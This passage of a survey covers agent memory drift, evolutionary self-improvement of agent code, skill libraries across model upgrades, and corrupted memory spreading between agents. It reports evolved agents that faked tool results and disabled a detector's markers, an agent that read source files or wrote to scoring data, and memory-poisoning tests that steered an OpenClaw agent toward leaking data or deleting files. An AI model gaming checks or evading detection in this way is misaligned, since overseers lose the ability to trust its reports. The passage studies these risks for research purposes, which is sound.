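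Correcting a fact may also leave in place conclusions that the agent drew from it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tests this by having an agent save an intermediate answer, correcting the facts behind it, and then asking a question that depends on them. If the invoice agent noted in March that a supplier was based in France, and saved the conclusion that its invoices should be in euros, correcting the first note in June wouldn't change the second. Deleting everything derived from the old fact could remove conclusions that are still right.

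### How summarising distorts a preference

A note can also become wrong even when the facts it records haven't changed. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary drops "mildly", a later one turns "likes" into "loves very spicy food", and eventually the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. They call this semantic drift and attribute it to repeated lossy compression, in which each summary is based on the previous one and leaves something out.

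The same thing could happen to a preference about phone calls. Suppose the invoice agent also keeps its owner's calendar, and she takes calls from eight to noon on weekdays, or 20 hours a week.

| Version | Text in the store | Hours ruled out each week |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's words | "If possible, no calls before ten on Mondays." | None strictly |
| First summary | "No calls before ten on Mondays." | 2 |
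| Second summary | "No calls on Monday mornings." | 4 |
| Third summary | "No morning calls." | 20 |

The first summary drops "if possible", the second drops the hour and the third drops the day, though each looks like a fair shortening of the version above it. An agent that correctly follows the third summary will refuse a call with a client who can only talk at eleven on Thursday. In the Price equation, these changes are all transmission bias.

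Lam and colleagues measure the drift after T updates as

δ(M_T, K) = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K))

M_T is the memory after those updates and K is an accurate record. E turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sim is high when two such lists are alike. This score is easy to compute but could miss the change that matters. "No calls on Monday mornings" and "No morning calls" are very similar texts, yet the second rules out five times as many hours. Another reason for caution is that similarity search failed to separate current facts from outdated ones in Murshed's results. Counting refused calls would be a better measure.

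The proposed remedy is to keep an unalterable log of what happened and periodically correct the memory against it. If each summary adds at most ε of error, the total after T summaries can reach Tε. Correcting the memory every N summaries keeps the error within about Nε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. For 100 summaries with a correction after every tenth, the limit falls from 100ε to about 10ε.

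Both figures are worst cases. Errors in random directions would partly cancel, but shortening tends to remove qualifications, which shifts every version in the same direction. Chong and colleagues found a consistent shift of this kind when a model paraphrased whole prompts. Lam and colleagues' argument is conceptual, without measurements, and their limit holds only if the corrections work.

Lam and colleagues also propose checking each new note against a protected set of core facts and rejecting any that contradict them. This would stop many false notes, but it could also stop the agent from learning that its user has moved house. In general, a store that strongly resists corruption is likely to be slow to record real changes. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that telling drift from a genuine update is an unsolved problem. Zhou and colleagues' system instead lets repeated new evidence displace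 an old note.

### Copying a file and rewriting it

Copying a file preserves every character, including any mistakes. A clone made after the third summary therefore inherits the mistaken note "No morning calls" exactly. The transcripts usually aren't copied, so the clone may not have the owner's original words, which would give it less chance than its parent of finding the error.

Rewriting a whole memory file puts more at risk than editing part of it, and Anthropic's memory tool can do both. One command replaces an exact string and leaves the rest of the file alone. Claude may also ask to create a file under a name that already exists, and an application can treat this as a request to overwrite the file. Claude then has to write out again everything that should be kept, including notes unrelated to the change.

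In one task with company contracts, several agents summarised the contracts' terms in a shared table, and the legal brief that Claude wrote from their work covered 41 of 57 required facts. Claude then revised the instructions so that each contract had its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted word for word. The new brief covered all 57, according to Lorica. Quotation may not explain all of the improvement, because the agents had also been overwriting one another's entries in the table.

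Keeping everything word for word also has drawbacks, judging by Sonnet 3.7's 413 files. A routine is useful on a new website because it leaves out the details of the old one, and a dreaming job has to rewrite a note to correct it. The prompts in *Lineage Is Memory* also improved through cumulative rewriting, but each version was checked with a score, whereas nothing checked the summaries of the owner's preference.

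An agent can keep both the summaries and the originals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents spent 128 sessions building a wiki, a set of linked summary pages, from about 350,000 company files. Claude then answered 25 questions about the files. 机器之心 reports that Claude's answers met 48% of the grading criteria with the wiki alone, 53% with a search of the original files and 61% with both.

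## How does evolutionary search change prompts and agent code around a frozen model?

Researchers can use evolutionary search to deliberately change an agent's prompt or code while its weights stay the same. A language model writes variants, and the researchers test them and build on some of the results. An agent's notes, by contrast, change as a side effect of its work, often with nobody testing the new version against the old.

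```
population = {starting agent}
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = choose(population)
    child  = rewrite(parent)      # a language model edits a copy
    score  = test(child)
    if keep(child, score):
        add child to population
return the best agent found
```

The loop meets the three conditions for evolution. Rewriting creates variation, a child resembles its parent because it starts as a copy, and choosing which variants to keep and copy gives some more offspring than others. But people design the score, so this is closer to breeding than to natural selection.

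Besides the choice of parents, transmission bias can be a large source of improvement here, because a language model given a description of a failure often proposes a sensible fix.

The automatic test lets the loop run unattended. Ren and colleagues describe a 1980s precursor, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which rewrote its own rules of thumb but depended on its user to remove the unproductive ones.

### Evolving prompts

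Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues published in 2023, evolves instructions for tasks such as maths word problems. Each member of its population has task prompts and a mutation prompt, an instruction for rewriting them. The program draws two members, tests both on a sample of problems, and replaces the loser with a rewritten copy of the winner.

Sometimes the model also rewrites the mutation prompt, following a further instruction that stays fixed. Mutation prompts aren't scored themselves, but each is passed on with the task prompts it was used to write, so the population inherits a way of producing variation along with the variants. Suppose one mutation prompt is "make the instructions shorter" and another is "include worked steps". If task prompts written with the second win more contests, that mutation prompt spreads too.

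EvoPrompt, by Qingyan Guo and colleagues, uses fixed rewriting instructions taken from older evolutionary algorithms. In one version, the model combines two parent prompts and then alters the result. In another, it alters only the parts where two prompts differ, on the theory that whatever good prompts share is probably worth keeping.

In both methods, the rewriter gets little information about why a prompt failed. GEPA, published by Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues in 2025, gives the model records of the parent prompt's runs, with feedback such as error messages, and has it diagnose what went wrong before editing the prompt. GEPA also keeps any prompt that does best on at least one problem, even if its average is poor, so that prompt can still be revised into new ones. Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA could beat reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, with far fewer test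 runs.

As Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *DarwinX*, prompt optimisers like Promptbreeder do not change an agent's tools or control flow. For example, if an agent's only editing tool overwrites whole files, improving its prompts will not change that tool.

### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice for a real AI system. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether rewrites helped.

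The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves the Python code of a coding agent. The first agent used a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests that check each fix. The first agent solved 20% of the tasks it was given.

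An iteration starts with the archive, which holds every earlier agent that still works. Each agent i gets a weight:

w_i = 1/(1 + e^{−10(α_i − 0.5)}) × 1/(1 + n_i)

Here α_i is the agent's score and n_i is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has not explored much. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total weight. With three agents in the archive, the chances might be:

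| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |

The second-best agent is the likeliest parent, and even the worst has a real chance.

If the search picks the 40% agent as a parent, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that agent failed, along with its attempted fix and the hidden tests. o1 then proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent carries out the request on its own code to produce the child. One edit replaced whole-file overwriting with a command that changes an exact piece of text. Another made the agent check its own fix and reject it if it altered only test files.

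The child first attempts 10 tasks, which test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.

In the last step, a child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Only about half of the children qualified. The parent also stays in the archive, so one bad edit can't end a promising lineage. The loop ran for 80 iterations and produced one new agent in each. Agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping children.

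### What do the archive and self-modification add?

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of shorter programming exercises in several languages, scores rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
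|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, but the first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the search made almost no progress, because every edit had to build on the latest one, however bad. The archive also keeps weaker agents available as parents. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, and a search that always built on the current best agent would probably have abandoned that lineage.

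Self-modification mattered less. When the unimproved first agent made all the edits, the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. The other 11 fit the claim that better coders also make better edits to themselves, but they may have another cause. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 for a run without the archive or with a fixed editor, so the versions had equal numbers of iterations but not equal spending. Each SWE-bench figure also seems to come from a single run. (Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result at least is repeatable.)

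### Judging a parent by its descendants

An agent can be good at fixing bugs and poor at producing better agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore score a parent by its whole clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

clade score = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 20 and 22, while agent B passes only 24 but its children pass 33 and 36. A scores higher on its own, 50% against 40%, but B's clade, meaning B and its children, passes 93 of 180 tests against 72 for A's. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk.

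The search draws a random plausible value for each clade, with a wider spread for those tested less, and expands the agent with the highest draw. A little-tested line can therefore be chosen even when another has a higher score. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on a child that keeps failing.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues checked whether clade scores predict the best result an agent's descendants reach, leaving out the tests that would have made the comparison circular. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the measure that guides the Darwin Gödel Machine's search. These figures give more weight to agents that were tested more. When all agents count equally, the correlations are closer, at 0.51 and 0.41, although clade scores keep a wide lead on Polyglot.

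Starting from 40% on the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less computing time, 517 processor-hours against 1,231, which is firmer evidence of an advantage.

Both systems rely on the fact that editing an agent's code is itself a coding task. An agent that marked essays could get much better at marking without getting any better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself, in one editable program. The procedure that makes the edits can therefore change as well. Promptbreeder did something similar for prompts, although its top-level instruction stayed fixed.

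In these experiments the meta agent gained a persistent memory and a way of tracking performance, among other things. Such improvements carried over to other domains and accumulated across runs. They are also harder to judge than a better editing tool. A change to the meta agent may not show in the child's score and might appear only in the grandchildren's, which is a good reason to score whole clades.

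### A rule against losing solved tasks

An edit that helps with databases may break something the agent could already do with spreadsheets. DarwinX, a system from the software company Salesforce, limits such losses. For each task t, let Δ_t be the child's success rate minus the parent's. The search considers two sums:

g = Σ Δ_t (net gain)

R = Σ max(0, −Δ_t) (total loss)

A child qualifies if g is positive and R is no more than a small tolerance δ.

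Suppose a parent always solves tasks A and B and never solves C, D or E. One child always solves A and C but fails B one time in three, so g is 2/3 and R is 1/3. Another always solves C, D and E but never A or B, so g is 1 and R is 2. If δ is 1/2, the search accepts the first child and rejects the second, even though the second solves more tasks.

A model then reads the evidence and decides whether to promote the child or revert the edit. Before a promoted child can become a parent, the system retests it on tasks that its lineage has already solved. This retesting limits losses but does not prevent all of them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the final agent did better than the original on 36 tasks, the same on 43 and worse on 9.

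The largest gain came on WebArena-Infinity, a set of browser tasks in ten applications, including an email service and a payments wallet. The search used 300 synthetic tasks and an AI judge. It kept 26 iterations and reverted 36. Zhang, Dai and colleagues then tested the result on 1,260 tasks that the search had never used, and ordinary code checked the answers. Success rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, with GPT-5.5 frozen throughout.

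The search mostly changed procedure. It added four skills with instructions to write down the exact result required, make the change, and then check both the screen and the stored data. It also rewrote a system prompt rule that had allowed only clicking through the interface, to permit a limited alternative.

However, Salesforce's agent, a coding agent adapted to control a browser, was a weak starting point. Browser Use, an existing browser scaffold, scored 86.1% with the same GPT-5.5. The search raised Salesforce's agent 6.9 points above that, so much of its 49.5-point rise was catching up. DarwinX's population also contributed less here than its design suggests. The search repeatedly merged different lines but reverted every merge, and the gains came through a single short line of descent.

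### Winning the test and missing its purpose

Zhang, Hu and colleagues once changed the Darwin Gödel Machine's goal to stopping their coding agent from making up tool results. The agent sometimes claimed to have run a tool when it had not, and invented the output, including passing test results.

The scaffold put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents scored up to 1 for avoiding this and up to 2 if they also used real tools throughout.

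One line of agents made legitimate progress and reached 1.67. Another got the perfect score of 2 after only two edits, because its code had stopped writing the markers the detector needed, against explicit instructions. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could no longer find them.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming happened more often when the code was visible. Hiding it was not enough, because the agents could still edit the log the detector relied on. A safer design would record tool calls somewhere the evolving code can't reach.

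A search favours edits that raise the score, whether they fix a fault or conceal it, so this can happen without any agent intending to cheat. A child agent would inherit the concealment like any other code. Anything the score doesn't measure, including safety behaviour, can also deteriorate for the same reason.

Search doesn't always make gaming worse. In the WebArena-Infinity experiment, Zhang, Dai and colleagues found that the original agent had broken the rules in 293 attempts, for instance by reading the application's source files or writing directly to its scoring data. The evolved agent did so in 17. Its new skills gave it a legitimate way to finish tasks on which the original had looked for shortcuts. The headline figures count rule-breaking successes as failures. Without that correction, the success rate rises from 53.0% to 94.4%, so about 8 points of the 49.5-point headline gain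 come from breaking the rules less often.

### How much of the gain is overfitting?

A search can also overfit, which means improving on its own test tasks in ways that don't carry over to others. Luck alone produces some of this. Suppose 80 agents are equally good and each has a 40% chance on each of 60 tasks. On average they pass 24, but the luckiest will typically pass about 33, or 55%. A search whose edits did nothing could therefore report a 15-point gain. (Real tasks leave less room for luck, because an agent nearly always passes some and nearly always fails others.)

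The Darwin Gödel Machine's extra 140 tasks reduce this problem, and its 30-point gain is too large to attribute to chance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's two-task lead could easily be chance.

A better check is to compare the gain on the tasks a search used with the gain on tasks it didn't.

| Search | Gain on the search's own tasks | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | 30.0 points | 14.7 on Polyglot |
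| Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot | 24.0 points | 4.5 on SWE-bench |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified | 8.2 points | 5.3 on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite |
| DarwinX on TerminalWorld | 49.5 points | 7.3 on 41 unseen tasks |

Every search gained less elsewhere, but the shortfall isn't a pure measure of overfitting. SWE-bench tasks often need edits to several files and Polyglot exercises mostly need one, so a scaffold suited to the first may simply have less to offer the second. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's row is the fairest comparison, because both sets of tasks are bug fixes and the model was the same. By that measure about two-thirds of the gain was general. (Whether a scaffold also suits a different model is a separate problem.)

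Results on TerminalWorld, another set of command-line tasks, show most clearly that gains in training may not carry over to unseen tasks. The score that guided the search rose from 50.5% to 100%, on a changing selection of training tasks. On 41 unseen tasks, the agent went from solving 25 to solving 28, which could be chance. Another version of the agent, with skills added before this search began, also solved 28. Four specialists from the search solved between 24 and 27, so the training score was a poor guide to which would do best.

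WebArena-Infinity is the best evidence that the gains extend to new tasks, since the search used neither the final tasks nor the code that checked them. The search did use most of the ten applications in the final test, so the result shows that the agent could handle new tasks in familiar software. The main email application was not used in the search, and success on its tasks still rose from 25.0% to 98.3%.

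*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite of itself only after the rewrite has been evaluated on hidden tasks. This prevents the agent from tailoring an edit to tasks it has seen. But if the same hidden tasks are used to judge hundreds of edits, the search will gradually favour versions that happen to suit those tasks, so the final score should come from tasks that weren't used to choose any edits.

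## What happens to instruction files and skill libraries when the model is replaced?

AI companies release new models every few months, and an agent's owner can often switch to one by changing a single setting. The instruction files, skills and notes stay in their folders. In symbols, the agent goes from π_θ([x; M(x)]) to π_θ′([x; M(x)]), with new weights θ′ but the same store M. The upgraded agent inherits the stored text unchanged, but that text may not produce the same behaviour.

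### How agents came to write their own files

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, was an early agent that built a library of its own skills. It used a frozen GPT-4 to play Minecraft. To learn to make a tool, for example, it wrote a short program, ran it in the game and revised it after errors. Once the model judged that the program worked, the scaffold saved it with a description. On later tasks, the scaffold searched the descriptions and put the best matches in the prompt, so new programs could build on old ones. The library also improved the performance of a different agent, AutoGPT.

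Common file formats have since made this kind of state easier to move. AGENTS.md, which dates from August 2025, is a file in a software repository that tells coding agents how to work there. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of over 60,000 public repositories with such files. Many coding agents have a command that makes them explore a repository and write the file themselves.

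Two months later, Anthropic introduced the SKILL.md format, which OpenClaw also uses. Each file opens with the skill's name and a one-line description, and an agent normally sees only these until it decides the skill fits the task. Several companies' agents can load files in this format, so an owner who changes supplier can keep the same skills.

*CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chemistry and materials science. Its agent first searches its memory for an earlier solution to adapt. If that fails, or the task is too complex, other agents search the web, write code and debug it. The system can save the resulting routines for other agents or scientists to use later.

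With GPT-5, CASCADE solved 93.3% of attempts at 116 research tasks, compared with 35.4% when the same model had one try without searching or debugging. But the researchers switched off all memory tools for this test, so nothing passed from one task to the next. The result shows that the agent can work out a new procedure, and leaves open how much a saved one helps. (A simpler agent with only web search and debugging scored 89.7%.)

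### One skill, from a failure to a prompt

*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of one skill in detail. The agent ran on Qwen-3.6-27B, a model with downloadable weights, and did simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment. It kept getting stuck in a loop of picking up an object, examining it and putting it back.

A model read records of these failures and proposed a skill called "goal-directed-action". The skill didn't raise the agent's score on a separate set of tasks, so the system rejected it but kept a record of the attempt. The next proposal, "break-repetition-loop", had a more concrete rule, "Never Return an Item to Its Origin Location". It raised the score, so the system added it to the library. When other loops appeared, the system added a rule that the agent should perform each type of operation only once per item.

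The system stores a second file beside each SKILL.md file, recording which failures led to the skill. The cloned invoice agent lacked this kind of record. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) describes also storing each accepted later edit as a new numbered version. The scaffold loads only the newest version and keeps the others for inspection.

In the *WikiSkill* experiments, the scaffold put the full text of every skill in the system prompt at the start of an episode, so the agent could follow the rule about loops without first getting stuck in one. Over three complete runs of the process, evolved skills raised average success on ALFWorld from 52.8% to 77.6%.

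### Do the files help?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest controlled comparison, tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on the same 87 tasks, from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with human-curated skills, and ordinary code checked the results. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

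On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also tested skills that agents wrote for themselves. One session studied the task and wrote skills without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with those skills.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
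| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Some self-written skills contained mistakes stated as fact. In a task about a scanned object, one skill gave the unit of the coordinates as millimetres. Both later sessions used that unit and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept answers based on millimetres as well. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never opened the skills. That explains why they didn't help, but an unopened file shouldn't push a score below the baseline, so the size of the loss remains partly unexplained. The loss was only 1.3 points in the benchmark's first version, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills.

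These results are weak evidence against machine-written skills in general. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) notes, the agents wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately, with no library built up in advance. They also did not test and revise the skills, a step that led to the rejection of "goal-directed-action". *Skill∞* (2026) added automatic optimisation and reached 60.7% on SkillsBench, against 56.4% for human-curated skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for plain self-written ones. Comparisons within one paper are safer because, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes, the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions. Plain self-written skills seem to do poorly mainly because they are untested first drafts.

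The evidence on instruction files is less encouraging. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written an AGENTS.md or similar file. Each agent worked once without the file, once with the developers' version and once with an agent-generated version. They also tested generated files on 300 older tasks from SWE-bench.

Generated files lowered the success rate by about 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. Generated files also raised costs by 20% to 23%. Using a stronger model to write the files didn't reliably help.

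The agents did follow the files. They used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. An inherited instruction can therefore have a large and reliable effect on behaviour without making the agent any more successful. (The tests covered only Python, and success at a task doesn't measure whether the code follows a project's conventions, which is one reason to write such a file.)

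### What carries over to another model?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two other models.

| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 points |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 points |

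The evolved scaffold helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than the older Claude model it had evolved with. With the starting scaffold, the newer model did no better than the older one, which suggests that poor tools had limited its performance. The gain on o3-mini, a model from another company, was only a third of the gain on the older Claude.

The evidence on skill libraries is more detailed, because Tang and colleagues took the skills that three of their models had evolved and also ran them on other models. Two of their models can roughly represent an upgrade from Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, to the newer and larger Qwen-3.6-27B. An owner making this upgrade can delete the old skills, keep them or run a new round of skill evolution.

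| Task | Old model, own skills | New model, no skills | New model, old skills | New model, own skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.7% | 33.9% | 62.6% | 61.9% |
| Web search | 39.4% | 27.5% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Household tasks | 53.7% | 52.8% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| Questions on long documents | 28.5% | 42.1% | 52.9% | 53.7% |
| Spreadsheets | 21.1% | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% |

Deleting the skills would make the upgraded agent worse than the old one at mathematics and web search, even though the new model is about seven times larger. Keeping them gives most or all of the benefit of new skills in four of the five rows. On spreadsheets, the old skills don't help the new model, while skills of its own would double its score.

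The document skills slightly lowered the score of the small model that produced them, from 30.2% to 28.5%, but raised the larger model's by 10.8 points. The small model tended to lose track of the search procedure in a long document, while the larger one could carry it out. So a lineage can apparently hold a useful skill that none of its members can use until someone upgrades the model.

Other experiments have mostly also found that skills transfer between models, with a modest advantage for skills a model wrote itself. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) reports that skills from Claude Opus 4.6 raised six other models' scores by about 35 to 44 points. GPT-5.2 reached 65.0% with Claude's skills and 69.8% with its own, compared with 29.6% without any. In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), swapping skills between two models improved 11 of 12 set-ups, though only by 4.2 points on average.

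*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes Recuris, a system that evolved a memory for each benchmark using Doubao-2.0-Pro. Nine other models then used these memories unchanged. Scores rose in 22 of 24 comparisons, but the gain was statistically clear in only 10. On simulated customer service for a shop, Claude Opus 5 gained 15.6 points and Qwen3.6-35B gained 0.3.

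In that shop task, most of Doubao's own gain came from the part of the memory that tracks unfinished steps. Stored skills without this tracking added only 2 points. A reminder that an order still needs changing would probably help any model that tends to stop early, even if another model's failures inspired it.

*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that skills written on strong models often gave weak models little benefit, and sometimes left them worse off than with no skill. An owner who switches to a cheaper model could run into this problem. Lan and colleagues suspect that a strong model fills in steps that the text leaves out. Skills they adapted for a weak model also helped the strong one.

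A skill library may be more portable if it draws on several models' experience, because a procedure that works for several models is less likely to depend on behavior specific to one model. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills drawn from several models' experience reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from a single model.

### How a good file can spoil a better model

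The spreadsheet skills from Qwen-3.5-4B did far more damage to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much stronger model from another company.

| Model | No skills | Skills from Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5% | 18.1% |

Suppose a firm switches its spreadsheet agent from the small model to Gemini and keeps the agent's skills. The new agent scores 18.1%, lower than the one it replaced. Testing the skills and the new model separately would have favoured upgrading and keeping the skills, because the skills add 6.5 points on the small model and Gemini scores 50.5% without them, more than double the old agent's score.

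Tang and colleagues found two causes for the drop in Gemini's score. First, the skills included instructions to work in single-line Python commands and follow particular rules for converting text. These workarounds kept the small model from making errors, but they stopped Gemini from writing one complete script. Second, the skills split checking into many small steps, which could use up Gemini's allowance of actions before it finished. Deleting the files would return Gemini's score to 50.5%, and skills that Gemini evolved for itself raised it to 76.6%.

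Newer models may also follow old rules more readily than the rules' authors intended. An owner might have written "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" because an earlier model often failed to use the tool. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so such a line can make them use the tool when they shouldn't. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says that GPT-5.6 is already more concise than GPT-5.5, so an inherited "Be concise" can make its answers too short. It also says that repeating "ask first" in several places can make the model seek approval for harmless steps.

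Some inherited instructions become unnecessary when the model is replaced. Zhang, Dai and colleagues call a scaffold edit "dead weight" if a new model already behaves that way without it, but they had not measured how much of their own evolved scaffold would survive a change of model. In an August post on instruction files, Microsoft (2026) recommends deleting generic advice such as "Write clean, maintainable code", which a current model doesn't need. Unnecessary instructions still take up space in the prompt. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these figures directional, and they don't separate the effect of removing outdated instructions from that of removing ones that were always redundant.

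OpenAI's advice on upgrading has changed from model to model. *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommended switching the model first and editing only the prompts tied directly to it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI told developers to start again from the smallest prompt that worked, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*. The GPT-5.6 guide suggests starting with a working prompt, removing one group of instructions at a time, and running the same tests after each removal. This method is slower, but it would have exposed the harmful spreadsheet skills and kept the useful mathematics ones.

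Without such tests, a mismatch is easy to miss because the files still load normally. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) uses the term "silent staleness" for a related problem, in which a skill goes out of date because the software it describes has changed.

An upgrade can also invalidate safety tests. Suppose the invoice agent's old model kept asking permission to tidy folders, so its owner added the line "Don't ask about routine clean-ups." The old model still asked before deleting anything. A new model that follows instructions more closely might treat old emails as routine clean-up and delete them without asking. The developer's safety tests wouldn't have included the owner's line, and the owner has only seen the old model follow it. As with the spreadsheet skills, each test could look fine even though no one had tested the combination.

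*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that changes to a scaffold can weaken permission boundaries while improving other measures. It calls for safety rules that must hold after every change, and for a reserved set of tests to catch anything that gets worse. Replacing the model needs the same checks, with the new model running on the old files. The developer can test common templates in advance, but usually only the owner has the agent's accumulated files and can test them with the new model.

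## How does learned state spread between agents?

The invoice agent's rules can reach agents its owner doesn't know about. Someone can clone the agent, or it can start a sub-agent, and the new agent begins with some or all of the original's files. Agents that are already running can pick up the rules from one another through a shared memory store, a message board or a skill registry. A person can also copy text from one agent into another.

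| Route | How fast is it? | How accurate is it? |
|---|---|---|
| From parent to copy | Seconds, but only when someone wants another agent | Exact for every file that goes across, mistakes included |
| Between running agents | As soon as others read the post, and one post can have many readers | Exact for a downloaded skill, much looser for an idea that each agent retells |
| Through people | Hours to months | Exact if pasted whole, though people often pass on only part |

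Cloning spreads a rule only as fast as people want more agents, and it copies everything else in the workspace too. Through a shared store, a rule can spread without the rest of the workspace. An agent that nobody clones can still pass a rule to a hundred others, and shutting that agent down won't remove the rule from them. That is how the skill went from one agent to 51 without any cloning. A note can spread from an agent that does its job badly, as long as other agents find the note convincing.

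### What a copy inherits from people it never served

Suppose an accountancy firm clones the invoice agent for a second client. The copied memory store contains useful lessons about duplicates, but also the first client's bank details and the dates of her medical appointments. The clone could reveal these details in its answers to the second client.

This leak comes from copying memory wholesale, according to Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*. Saved memory often has no clear boundary between general knowledge about a task and private details about a user, and web agents already store far more about their users than their tasks require. The exposure also adds up. If the firm clones each client's agent to make the next one, the tenth client's agent could hold notes about nine people it has never worked for. (That is the worst case, because agents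 also delete and merge notes.)

A shared memory store can leak one user's information to another even when no agent is cloned. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent saves one member's preferred experimental methods in a shared playbook. When another member asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals unpublished work. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with synthetic users in which a search of pooled memories returned one user's entries to another.

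Copies of an agent also inherit its corrupted notes, so a false note has to get past the first agent only once. If a copy acts on the note and saves the results, those results then seem to support the note. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that undoing the damage requires finding every copy and everything derived from it.

Wang and colleagues measured how much a corrupted entry changes what an OpenClaw agent does. They gave the agent working Gmail and Stripe (online payment) accounts and tested 12 harmful scenarios, such as leaking financial data or deleting files, on four models. They tried to corrupt one kind of state, then made a request that could trigger the harm, usually in a later session. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without stopping to check.

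| State corrupted | Corrupted entry got in | Whole attempt succeeded | Harm followed once the entry was in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.6% | – |
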